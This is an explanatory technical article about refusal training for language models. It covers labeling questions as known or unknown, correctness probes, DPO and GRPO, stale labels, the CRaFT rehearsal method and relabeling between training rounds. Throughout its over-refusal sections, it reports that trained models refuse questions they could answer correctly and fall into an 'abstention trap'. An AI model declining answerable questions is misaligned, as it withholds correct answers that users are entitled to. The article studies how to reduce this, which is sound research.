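# Relabeling known and unknown questions and refitting correctness probes during refusal training

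## How refusal training works with one set of labels

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. A model asked where a minor composer was born will usually name a city, whether or not anything in its training supports that answer. Researchers call plausible but false output hallucination. One remedy is refusal training, a short additional round of training (fine-tuning) meant to make the model answer the questions it knows and reply "I don't know" to the others. This is separate from training a model to refuse harmful requests.

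Nobody can list what a model knows by inspecting its internals, so developers ask it each training question, check its answers and label the question known or unknown. The model learns when to refuse only from these labels. They describe the model as it was when tested, but training then changes it, so developers have to decide whether to update the labels and how often.

### The recipe

The method took shape in two papers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, put each training question to a model once and sorted the questions by whether the answer matched the reference answer. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, asked ten times, which yields a rate where a single try yields only a yes or no. They called the result an "Idk" (I don't know) dataset and built it from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, for Meta's model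 Llama-2-7b-chat. Their procedure has become the standard one:

1. Sample ten answers to every question, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
2. Check each answer against the reference. Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, a rule that agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA.
3. Divide the number of right answers by ten. This is the correctness rate.
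4. Compare the rate with a chosen threshold. A question at or above it gets the label "known", a question below it "unknown".
5. For a known question, keep a correct answer as the training target. For an unknown question, substitute a fixed sentence of refusal.
6. Fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs.

Every label comes from the starting model and stays in place until training ends, hence the name single-pass labeling. Take three questions, to which the model gives nine, five and one correct answers out of ten:

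| Question | Correct answers | Correctness rate | Label at threshold 0.5 | Label at threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | known | unknown |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | known | unknown |
| C | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | unknown | unknown |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model learns to answer A and B and to refuse C. Cheng and colleagues used 1.0 in their main experiments, which would teach the model to refuse all three questions, including the one it gets right nine times in ten. Developers choose the threshold based on how many errors they will tolerate. When Cheng and colleagues raised it, the trained model gave fewer correct answers and more justified refusals.

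Question B also shows how much a label depends on chance. Suppose the model's long-run rate of right answers on B is one half. Ten fresh samples will then contain five or more right answers about 62% of the time, and two labelings of the same unchanged model would disagree about B nearly half the time. With a threshold of 1.0, question A has this problem instead, because a model with a true rate of 0.9 gets all ten right only 35% of the time. Some labels will therefore flip between labelings even if training has not changed the model, so a count of flipped labels overstates how much its knowledge has changed.

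The main version of R-Tuning differs from the recipe at step 5. Zhang and colleagues kept the reference answer for every question and appended "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Their variant R-Tuning-R replaces the answer with an expression of ignorance, as the Idk dataset does. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the test questions from familiar subject areas after this training and got 87% of those right. The original model answered all of them and got 42% right.

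### Where a label comes from

Reference answers are the most direct source of labels. Each question needs a reference answer and a matching rule that allows for different wordings. This method labels a lucky guess "known" and a right answer in an unexpected format "unknown". Guessing matters most in multiple choice. Before Zhang and colleagues trained it, LLaMA-7B scored 26.77% on the familiar subjects of MMLU, an exam with four options per question, where random guessing would score 25%. Labeling from a single try per question would mark many lucky guesses "known". For multiple choice, researchers therefore often use the model's probability of giving the right option as its correctness rate.

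A developer without reference answers can fall back on self-consistency, the degree to which the sampled answers agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues tried this in a variant called R-Tuning-U. They sampled ten answers per question and computed the entropy

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the samples that give answer $j$. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, and the value rises as the answers scatter. The half of the questions with the highest entropy became the uncertain set. On ParaRel these labels did slightly better than labels from reference answers, while on MMLU the results were mixed. A fixed half-and-half split has a drawback for anyone who wants to relabel, though: it marks 50% of the questions as uncertain however much the model has learned in the meantime.

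The more serious weakness is that entropy can make a consistently wrong model look as if it knows the answer. In the example above, if the nine wrong answers to C are all the same, C has an entropy of 0.33. A has the same entropy, with nine right answers and one wrong. If the five wrong answers to B all differ, B has an entropy of 1.50. Ranking the questions by entropy therefore makes A and C look known and B look unknown.

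*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, possibly in different words, across fifteen further samples. Such errors are common enough to matter, and in the Qwen and Llama families they stayed about as frequent or rose slightly as models got larger, while other errors became much rarer. The paper compares several methods for telling errors from correct answers by their AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random error (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is perfect). Semantic entropy, which is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

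The third source is a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) whether its answer is correct. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used logistic regression:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector at the last token of the question, in the model's final layer; $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the fitted weights; and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b$ is positive, the question counts as known. The distance of $\mathbf{x}$ from the boundary, $|\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b| / \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, serves as a measure of confidence. The probe takes little compute because it can label a question before the model starts generating its answer. But fitting it still requires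 reference answers. An and colleagues fitted it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions that they had first sorted by whether the model's answer was correct, so it learned from labels with the usual faults.

An and colleagues found mixed results when they replaced single-answer R-Tuning labels with probe labels. They scored each trained model from 0 to 100 on a balance of good answers and good refusals. On TriviaQA, Llama3-8B scored 74.4 with R-Tuning labels, 75.7 when the probe read the question alone, and 73.4 when it read the question with its answer. Qwen3-8B scored about a point lower with either probe than with R-Tuning labels. Dropping doubtful questions brought a clearer gain. When they trained only on the quarter of the questions farthest from the probe's boundary, the better version reached 77.1 on Llama and 77.6 on Qwen.

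Probes are also poor at detecting errors that come from a model's learned associations with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, true or false. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago occur together in a great deal of text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" through much the same internal process that gives the right answer to where he studied. Probes on LLaMA-3-8B distinguished correct answers from these associative errors with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for errors with no strong tie to the subject.

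Tan and colleagues got better scores from probes on self-consistent errors, between 0.75 and 0.86 when they fitted and tested the probe on the same dataset. The two ranges don't contradict each other, because one group selected its hard cases by repetition and the other by reliance on the subject. A probe catches some confident errors that self-consistency misses, but it also misses many.

### Training on the labels

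Supervised fine-tuning shows the model each question with its target, an answer or a refusal, and adjusts the weights to make that target more probable. It's the simplest method, and step 6 above uses it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For a known question the correct answer is preferred to "I don't know", and for an unknown question "I don't know" is preferred to the model's wrong answer. The training minimizes

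$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses to question $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from that copy.

Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on half of the Idk data, then sampled responses from it to build preference pairs from the other half. The responses were therefore newer than the labels used to choose the preferred response. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the Idk recipe to models that also take images, in the same order of supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

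Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. It samples a group of responses to each question, gives each a reward, and makes responses above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If ten responses contain eight right answers, one wrong answer and one refusal, the average is 0.7, so the refusal becomes less likely. If they contain nine wrong answers and one refusal, the average is −0.9, so the refusal becomes more likely. The method doesn't need a stored label marking the question as known or unknown, because the group's rewards show how well the model is currently doing on it.

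### Over-refusal

The main side effect of this training is that the model refuses questions it could have answered correctly, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) named over-refusal in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. As evidence, they cite the Idk experiments, in which accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries.

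Those figures need a correction. In Cheng and colleagues' table, 45.05% and 24.65% are the shares of test questions labeled known, meaning the starting model answered them correctly ten times out of ten. The starting model's accuracy would be higher, because it sometimes answers other questions correctly too. The second number in each pair is indeed the share of correct answers after supervised fine-tuning.

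The same paper also gives a more direct measure, the share of known questions that the model refused. The fine-tuned model refused about 43% of the TriviaQA test questions labeled known, and these refusals made up 19.24% of the whole test set. In return, it gave wrong answers to only 6% of all test questions, and about 83% of the answers it gave were correct. DPO recovered much of the loss, bringing correct answers back up to 39.30%, but justified refusals fell from 46.19% to 38.59%. On Natural Questions, correct answers and justified refusals together came to 66.51% after DPO, compared with 69.92% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

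Newer reinforcement learning methods can teach refusal with less loss of accuracy. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B with a reward that treats admitting uncertainty as no worse than answering correctly. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper also tests the model with a prompt that rules out refusal, which is the way to tell whether a model has lost an answer or is withholding it.

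Out-of-date labels may be one cause of over-refusal, and an experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that wrong labels can increase it. When they trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from two other models, Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B, refusals of known questions rose from 19.24% of the test set to 27.68% and 36.37%. The borrowed datasets also contained more refusals overall, so the increase can't be attributed to mismatched labels alone. Over-refusal can also occur without stored labels. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in GRPO with fixed rewards for right answers, refusals and errors. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. Refusals earn the higher reward in those groups, so the model stops attempting answers before it has found the correct ones.

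### When to label again

A stale label is one that was right for the starting model but is wrong for the current one. Developers can deal with stale labels using four broad schedules. They can label once and accept the staleness, as in R-Tuning and the Idk work. They can label once, do a trial training run to see which questions shift, and correct the data before the real run, as Zhu and colleagues do. They can split training into rounds and relabel with the current model at the start of each. Or they can relabel at every training step, so that the signal is always on-policy, meaning it is computed from the current model's outputs.

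A developer can likewise fit a probe once and leave it frozen, or refit it on the current model's activations after a trial run, between rounds or at each step. A frozen probe can fail even where the model's answers stay the same, because training can change the activations it takes as input.

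## How far the labels move during training, and correcting for it once

In CRaFT, a method from Zhu and colleagues, the developer measures every question before and after one short trial run, leaves out those that training is likely to shift, and trains the original model on the rest.

### Two ways for labels to conflict

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two faults in the training data. The first, which they call static conflict, is that two questions can produce nearly identical activations in a model but get opposite labels because the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer the first question and refuse the second, and it may refuse both. To measure how common this is, they matched each unknown question with the known question that had the most similar activations, and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity (1.0 means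 the two vectors point the same way) was above a cutoff. Even with a cutoff of 0.97, they found substantial conflict across models and datasets.

CRaFT's remedy uses a second quantity, certainty, which measures how settled a model is on an answer, right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative entropy of the model's probabilities over the four options. For open questions, it is the average similarity in meaning between ten sampled answers. CRaFT keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, which moves the two groups further apart.

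They justify this by arguing that a small change in activations can flip an answer from right to wrong, while certainty changes smoothly. The argument works for a verdict on a single answer but is weaker for their multiple-choice experiments, where the correctness rate is itself a probability and also changes smoothly. Choosing low-certainty unknowns also tends to exclude self-consistent errors, which have high certainty, so the model gets little training in refusing the questions that produce them.

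The second fault, dynamic conflict, occurs when labels go stale during fine-tuning. If the model becomes able to answer a question partway through, the old target of "I don't know" still trains it to refuse.

### The rehearsal run

CRaFT looks for these questions with a trial run that Zhu and colleagues call rehearsal training:

1. Measure the starting model's correctness rate and certainty on every question. For MMLU, they read the probabilities of the four options. For TriviaQA, they sampled ten answers.
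2. Pick about 1,000 questions that the model already knows almost perfectly. On MMLU this meant a probability of at least 0.99 for the right option. On TriviaQA it meant ten right answers out of ten, with nearly identical meanings.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those questions and their ordinary answers, going through the data three times.
4. Measure every question again with the copy and subtract the first correctness rate from the second.
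5. Among the questions that began below the threshold, discard those whose correctness rate rose.
6. Rank the remaining questions by certainty and build the training set from them, with four refusals for every answer.
7. Fine-tune the starting model on this set.

Step 2 deliberately uses well-known questions. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly activates and refines knowledge a model already has. If so, training on familiar answers should bring out the shifts that fine-tuning itself causes, without adding new facts.

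Take four questions and a threshold of 0.5:

| Question | Rate before rehearsal | Rate after rehearsal | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | dropped |
| E | 0.3 | 0.1 | can stay as unknown |
| F | 0.0 | 0.0 | depends on the version of the rule |
| G | 0.7 | 0.3 | can stay as known |

CRaFT drops D, even though the copy still gets it wrong more often than right, because the filter depends on the direction of the change in the rate, not its final value. It keeps G as a known question, even though the copy now usually gets it wrong, because the filter only checks unknown questions. CRaFT therefore leaves outdated "known" labels in place, which train a model to answer questions it has forgotten. Such forgetting probably happens. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary TriviaQA answers with no refusals, correct answers on the test questions fell from 66.8%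 to 55.0% and wrong answers rose from 33.2% to 38.1%.

F exposes an inconsistency in the paper. The pseudocode keeps an unknown question only if its rate fell, while the diagram drops only questions whose rate rose. On MMLU the two rules give almost the same result, because a probability rarely stays exactly the same. On TriviaQA the difference could be large. If the model answered a question correctly zero times out of ten, the rate can't fall, so the pseudocode's rule would drop all the questions the model most clearly doesn't know.

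Rehearsal also gives only an estimate of how the real run will change the model. The copy trains only on answers, while four-fifths of the real training set is refusals. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, Zhu and colleagues also used a peak learning rate (which scales each weight adjustment) of 0.000001 in rehearsal and 0.000008 in refusal training, so the real run could change the model much more.

### How much the correctness rates moved

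Zhu and colleagues published drift counts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model began with a correctness rate below 0.5 on 5,175 of 14,042 MMLU questions and 42,457 of 87,622 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the number of these questions whose rate rose, for rehearsal sets of different sizes.

| Questions in rehearsal | MMLU questions that rose | TriviaQA questions that rose |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3,318 (64.1%) | 5,102 (12.0%) |
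| 500 | 3,252 (62.8%) | |
| 1,000 | 3,571 (69.0%) | 5,034 (11.9%) |
| 1,629 | 3,551 (68.6%) | |
| 3,000 | | 5,061 (11.9%) |
| 8,000 | | 9,553 (22.5%) |

The 69% is an upper limit on the share of "unknown" labels that went stale, because a question's rate has to rise to cross the threshold. The true share could be far smaller, since the 69% counts any rise, even one from 0.10 to 0.11 that leaves the label as good as before.

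The MMLU counts may not show that the model learned much. Low probabilities mostly rose, but the probability rose for only 9% to 23% of the 8,867 questions that began at 0.5 or above, depending on the size of the rehearsal set. Training could produce the same pattern by making the model slightly less sure of all its answers, right and wrong.

The counts also don't match the stated size of the training set. Dropping the 3,571 questions that rose leaves 1,604 unknown questions, but a training set of 5,000 MMLU questions with four refusals for every answer needs 4,000. The experiments must have used a higher threshold, a smaller set or repeated questions.

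### Sampling noise

The TriviaQA counts also contain sampling noise, because each one compares two sets of ten samples.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a true correctness rate of 0.4, ten samples will contain five or more right answers 36.7% of the time, which gives the question the label "known". Two labelings of an unchanged model therefore disagree with a probability of

$$2 \times 0.367 \times 0.633 \approx 0.46$$

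The problem shrinks quickly for questions further from the threshold:

| True correctness rate | Chance of the label "known" | Chance that two labelings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36.7% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 15.0% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Selecting the questions that score below 0.5 adds a bias, because some of them scored low through bad luck and will tend to do better the next time. When the question with a true rate of 0.4 falls below the cutoff, it has about three right answers on average, but a fresh set of ten samples will contain four on average. Its score then goes up 58% of the time without any training. For a question with a true rate of 0.2, the figure is 40%.

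Noise of this size could account for most of the drift on TriviaQA. If three in ten of the low-scoring questions had a true rate of 0.2 and the model never got the others right, about 12% would rise between two measurements of an unchanged model. Zhu and colleagues also found about 12% after rehearsal on 200, 1,000 and 3,000 questions. The share hardly changed as the amount of training grew fifteenfold, as one would expect from noise. The jump to 22.5% with 8,000 questions is harder to explain this way and probably includes real change. Measuring the starting model twice would have shown how much of the 12% was noise, and would have required only one more pass through the questions.

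MMLU doesn't have this problem because its correctness rate comes directly from the model's probabilities. The label movement on MMLU is real, but its size is unknown.

### Scoring a model whose knowledge has changed

To compare methods, Zhu and colleagues needed a single score that would reward correct answers and penalize errors without depending on old labels. They proposed the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS):

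$$\text{THS} = P_c' - P_w' \cdot \frac{P_c}{P_w}$$

Here $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the starting model's shares of correct and wrong answers, and $P_c'$ and $P_w'$ are the same shares after training. The starting model's own ratio of right to wrong sets the price of an error. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with 66.8% right and 33.1% wrong, so each error cancels about two correct answers. After CRaFT it had 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong:

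$$53.3 - 9.6 \times \frac{66.8}{33.1} \approx 33.9$$

The paper reports 34.0, a difference rounding can explain. A model that refuses questions at random keeps its old ratio of right to wrong answers and scores zero. One that refuses every question it used to get wrong and still answers the rest correctly scores its old accuracy, here 66.8, and a model that answers everything correctly scores 100. A negative score means the ratio got worse. Scores for different starting models aren't directly comparable, because the penalty for an error differs. For Llama-2-7b-chat on MMLU, an error cancels only about 0.86 correct answers.

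Cheng and colleagues counted a refusal as justified if the starting model had not known the answer. Zhu and colleagues argue for a new score, THS, because they consider the older approach unfair to a trained model. Its knowledge has changed, so they think the questions should be reclassified. In their example, the starting model gets 50 of 100 questions right. Two trained models each get 30 right, but the first makes 20 errors and the second only 15. The second has also learned five answers that the starting model lacked. A score based on the old labels gives no credit for those five, because under those labels the model should have refused. They calculate that the older score is 0.80 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, although the second gives as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. THS reverses the ranking, with 0.10 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

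THS is computed only from totals, so it avoids the old labels but can't distinguish a justified refusal from a withheld correct answer. To tell them apart, a developer still has to question the trained model with a forced-answer prompt.

### What the drift filter added

CRaFT combines a drift filter (steps 2 to 5) with a certainty filter (step 6). Zhu and colleagues also tested each filter separately. The table gives the THS on test questions from the same source as the training questions or, for MMLU, from another part of the same exam.

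| Model and test | Plain labels | Drift filter only | Certainty filter only | Both (CRaFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 11.3 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 19.7 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 20.4 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 18.8 | 20.5 | 12.8 | 21.5 |

On its own, the drift filter made almost no difference to Llama 2. The two MMLU scores in the Llama 2 row are unreliable. The paper reports 11.3 and 11.5, but its published shares of right and wrong answers give 10.3 and 10.7. On Llama 3, the filter raised scores by 4.6 points on MMLU and 1.7 on TriviaQA.

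It helped more when added to the certainty filter, raising the score by 2.2 points for Llama 2 on TriviaQA and, for Llama 3, by 6.8 points on MMLU and 8.7 on TriviaQA. For Llama 2 on MMLU, however, adding it lowered the score from 13.0 to 12.5. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, the certainty filter alone did much worse than plain labels, so most of the 8.7-point gain made up for damage from that filter. CRaFT scored 2.7 points higher than plain labels there.

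Results on unfamiliar questions were uneven. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the drift filter alone cut Llama 3's score from 12.2 to 6.5, while the two filters together raised it to 21.4. On Natural Questions, Llama 3's score stayed close to zero with plain labels, the drift filter and full CRaFT, so none of the three taught it to choose which questions to refuse any better than chance.

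The gains on MMLU varied with the size of the rehearsal set. With Llama 3, CRaFT scored 27.7 after rehearsal on 200 questions, 28.4 with 500, 34.0 with 1,000 and 31.2 with 1,629. The main results use 1,000, the best of the four. With 200, the gain over the certainty filter alone shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.5. This spread of six points in CRaFT's scores makes it hard to say how much the drift filter helps on MMLU, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that CRaFT is robust to the size of the set because it beat the other baselines every time. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, the scores stayed between 23.2 and 23.9.

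CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, but in all four rows of the table, the model gave fewer correct answers after CRaFT than after training on plain labels. The biggest change was on MMLU with Llama 3, where correct answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3%, errors fell from 21.6% to 9.6% and refusals rose from 14.5% to 37.1%. The drift filter alone also lowered the share of correct answers every time. CRaFT got a better balance by making the models more cautious, so its gains came from fewer errors.

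One reason may be the fixed ratio of four refusals to one answer. When the filter removes a suspect question, another unknown question replaces it, so the model still trains on just as many refusals. A developer who mainly wants to reduce over-refusal would probably have to change the ratio as well as the labels.

### Evidence from newer models

Zhu and colleagues tested only Llama-2-7b-chat (2023) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, though research on the same underlying problem covers some.

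Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can still judge which questions they can answer after training changes what they know. They asked each model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and divided the probability of yes by the combined probability of yes and no. They then compared this score with whether the model answered correctly. Fine-tuning on factual answers raised accuracy in all seven models, Llama-3.1-8B and six sizes of Qwen2.5, but in six of the seven the score got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, where accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while the score's AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance.

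Some models started to underestimate what they knew, while the larger Qwen models became more likely to claim knowledge they lacked. A filter that only checks for newly answerable questions would miss the second kind of error.

Old labels can still help a lot. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) labeled individual claims in long training answers only once, using the base model (the model before any instruction training). For each claim, they wrote five questions and sampled two answers to each. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. Another model then removed the unknown claims from each training answer, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little was left.

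When Qwen3-4B was asked for 500 short biographies, fine-tuning on the cleaned data instead of ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2% and refusals from 4 to 252. The number of supported claims fell by about half, so the model became more reliable by making far fewer claims.

They also tested deliberately wrong labels by varying the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training answers, while keeping the numbers of answers and refusals the same. With only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported. With half known and half unknown, the figure was 39.5%, barely better than the 39.1% with only unknown claims. That many bad labels removed nearly all the benefit of labeling. The experiment doesn't show what happens with 5% or 10% bad labels, which may be closer to what ordinary drift produces.

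A model's readiness to refuse can also change a lot between stages of training. Becker and colleagues compared public checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On the same 500 biographies, it refused 9 times after supervised fine-tuning, 200 times after DPO and 229 times after reinforcement learning. A developer who checks for over-refusal after the first stage may therefore get a very different result after the second. The comparison doesn't measure staleness, because these checkpoints had a different training history and no known/unknown labels from this experiment.

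### Labeling under several checkpoints

CRaFT discards questions whose status is changing, while Fu and colleagues keep them and train the model to recognize the change. They call their method knowledge-delta training. The knowledge delta is the difference between the starting weights and the weights after the model has learned new facts.

Training starts with facts. The model produces 32 answers to each question, and a correction replaces only the wrong part of a wrong answer. If the model writes "I think the author was Charlotte Brontë" when the correct answer is Jane Austen, it trains only on the replacement name. Fu and colleagues save checkpoints during this training.

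They then freeze those checkpoints and test each one on every question. A question that the model gets wrong at the first checkpoint and right at the third has the label "no" for the first and "yes" for the third. A separate small set of weights, the judgment adapter, attaches to each checkpoint in turn and learns to predict that checkpoint's label. The training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{|Q|(T+1)} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log P_{\kappa_t,\varphi}\left(y_t(q) \mid q\right)$$

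where $Q$ is the set of questions, $\kappa_t$ stands for the knowledge weights at checkpoint $t$, $\varphi$ for the judgment adapter and $y_t(q)$ for whether that checkpoint answers $q$ correctly. Only $\varphi$ changes. Because the same question appears with different labels, the adapter can't do well by memorizing one label for each question. It has to pick up on something in the state of the model. The earlier checkpoints also supply examples of failure, which would be scarce at the end, when the model gets 97% of its training questions right.

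Fu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 5,000 TriviaQA questions for training and 1,000 for testing. In a final stage, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason briefly, judge whether it could answer, and then either answer or explain why it couldn't.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC of the judgment | Said yes when wrong | Said no when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
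| After learning the facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After knowledge-delta training | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

Knowledge-delta training restored the model's judgment of its own answers and improved it beyond its original level. The last column, the closest measure here of over-refusal, also ended higher than it began. The final model was better than the starting model at spotting its errors but more likely to doubt its correct answers.

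The same team also split the 5,000 questions into three groups, taught them to the model one after another, and compared two judgment adapters. One was frozen after the first group, and the other was retrained after each group. The frozen adapter's AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then 0.754, while the retrained adapter's stayed at about 0.80. By the third update, the model with the frozen adapter gave a "yes" judgment on 75.2% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 19.5% with the retrained adapter.

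Part of that large gap comes from where the cutoff between yes and no is set. In a separate small experiment, a fixed adapter kept an AUROC above 0.80 at every checkpoint of a single update, but its errors shifted from too cautious near the starting model to too confident on new questions at later checkpoints. An adapter can therefore still rank questions well when its cutoff is out of date, and moving the cutoff is much less work than retraining.

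These results don't show that a developer needs several checkpoints. In preliminary experiments, Fu and colleagues trained the judgment of Qwen2.5-7B once, after ordinary fine-tuning on facts, and its AUROC rose from 0.724 in the starting model to 0.824. One relabeling at the end may therefore be as good, though the setups differ and these numbers can't prove it. The method also seems to need a model that already has some ability to assess itself. Llama 2, one of the two models in the CRaFT experiments, stayed at an AUROC of 0.500 even after training on judgment.

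The reinforcement learning stage reintroduces a stored label, which marks each training question as answerable or unanswerable. The reward depends on this label: a correct answer earns 2.0 points if the question is marked answerable and loses 0.5 points if it is marked unanswerable. If the model learns an answer after the question is marked unanswerable, it is penalized for answering correctly, which is another form of dynamic conflict.

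Knowledge-delta training was designed for models that are deliberately taught new facts, and Fu and colleagues tested it on short factual questions with at most three updates. In refusal training, the drift is a side effect, and the training questions labeled unknown don't come with answers to learn, so there may be less reason to reassess which questions the model can answer.

### Removing doubtful questions without relabeling

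Borderline questions cause much of the trouble described so far. Their labels flip most often between two samplings, and a small change in the model is enough to move them across the threshold. A developer could leave them out, as An and colleagues do by training only on the quarter of questions farthest from their correctness probe's boundary. They fit the probe once, on the starting model, and don't update anything afterward.

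To check that distance from the probe's boundary was what mattered, they trained Qwen3-8B on three different quarters of the data. On TriviaQA, the model scored 77.6 when trained on the farthest quarter, 74.6 on a middle quarter and 73.2 on the nearest. On Natural Questions, the scores were 61.6, 58.4 and 58.0. For the tenth of the questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, which is close to guessing, so many of those labels were probably wrong.

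Stricter filtering isn't always better. When An and colleagues kept half of the questions, the TriviaQA score was 75.6. It peaked when they kept a quarter, then fell to 73.4 with an eighth and 68.1 with a sixteenth. They attribute the fall to a shortage of training data.

A developer can get some of the same benefit without a probe. An and colleagues also tried sampling ten answers per question and keeping only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. This scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, compared with 75.0 for labels from a single answer. It was 1.4 points behind the probe that reads only the question and 0.6 ahead of the probe that reads both the question and its answer. The filter is very effective against sampling noise, because a question the model answers correctly half the time passes it only about once in 500 tries.

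This kind of filter should also protect against moderate drift, because when the model almost never gets a question right, its accuracy has to rise a lot before the label becomes wrong. But An and colleagues didn't measure correctness again after training, so nobody has checked this. The filter also doesn't help when the model fully learns the answer to a question during training.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) gives each of these questions a graded estimate of how well the model knows it, and uses that estimate to guide fine-tuning instead of removing the question. A small error in a correctness rate near 0.5 then no longer has to change the training target from an answer to a refusal.

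The mix of labels can matter as much as their accuracy. An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and found that a larger share of known questions led to both more correct answers and more errors. Any filter or relabeling that changes this share will change how often the model refuses, even if every label is right. Zhu and colleagues controlled for this by fixing the ratio of known to unknown questions. Selecting questions by their distance from a probe's boundary doesn't fix the ratio, so part of the gain could come from a different mix.

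Zhu and colleagues' objection also applies to An and colleagues' scores. An and colleagues sort the test questions by whether the starting model answered correctly, but their scoring table has no entry for questions that the starting model got wrong and the trained model gets right. Comparing methods by these scores therefore won't show whether one teaches a model more new answers than another.

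## Relabeling between rounds of preference optimization

CRaFT and the probe filters take all their measurements before the real training run. A developer can also split that run into rounds and use the latest model to relabel the questions at the start of each one. DPO suits this because it trains on a prepared set of preference pairs, which the developer can replace between rounds. Rounds can be as short as a few training steps, but the studies closest to this procedure used two or three long ones.

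### The loop

Call the starting model $M_0$ and the model after $t$ rounds $M_t$. One round goes as follows:

1. Sample $k$ answers to every question from $M_t$, using a forced-answer prompt, which forbids refusal.
2. Compute the correctness rate $c_t(q)$. Without reference answers, use self-consistency instead, for example the share of samples that give the most common answer.
3. Compare the result with two thresholds. A question at or above the upper one is known, a question at or below the lower one is unknown, and anything in between is borderline.
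4. Build preference pairs according to the label.
5. Run DPO on the pairs, starting from $M_t$, to get $M_{t+1}$.
6. Test $M_{t+1}$ on held-out questions. If it has improved, go back to step 1 with the new model.

Two thresholds give more stable labels than one. If a question's true correctness rate is 0.5, two labelings with a single threshold disagree nearly half the time. With ten samples and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, one labeling gives "known" and the other "unknown" only about 6% of the time, but each labeling puts the question in the borderline group about two times in three.

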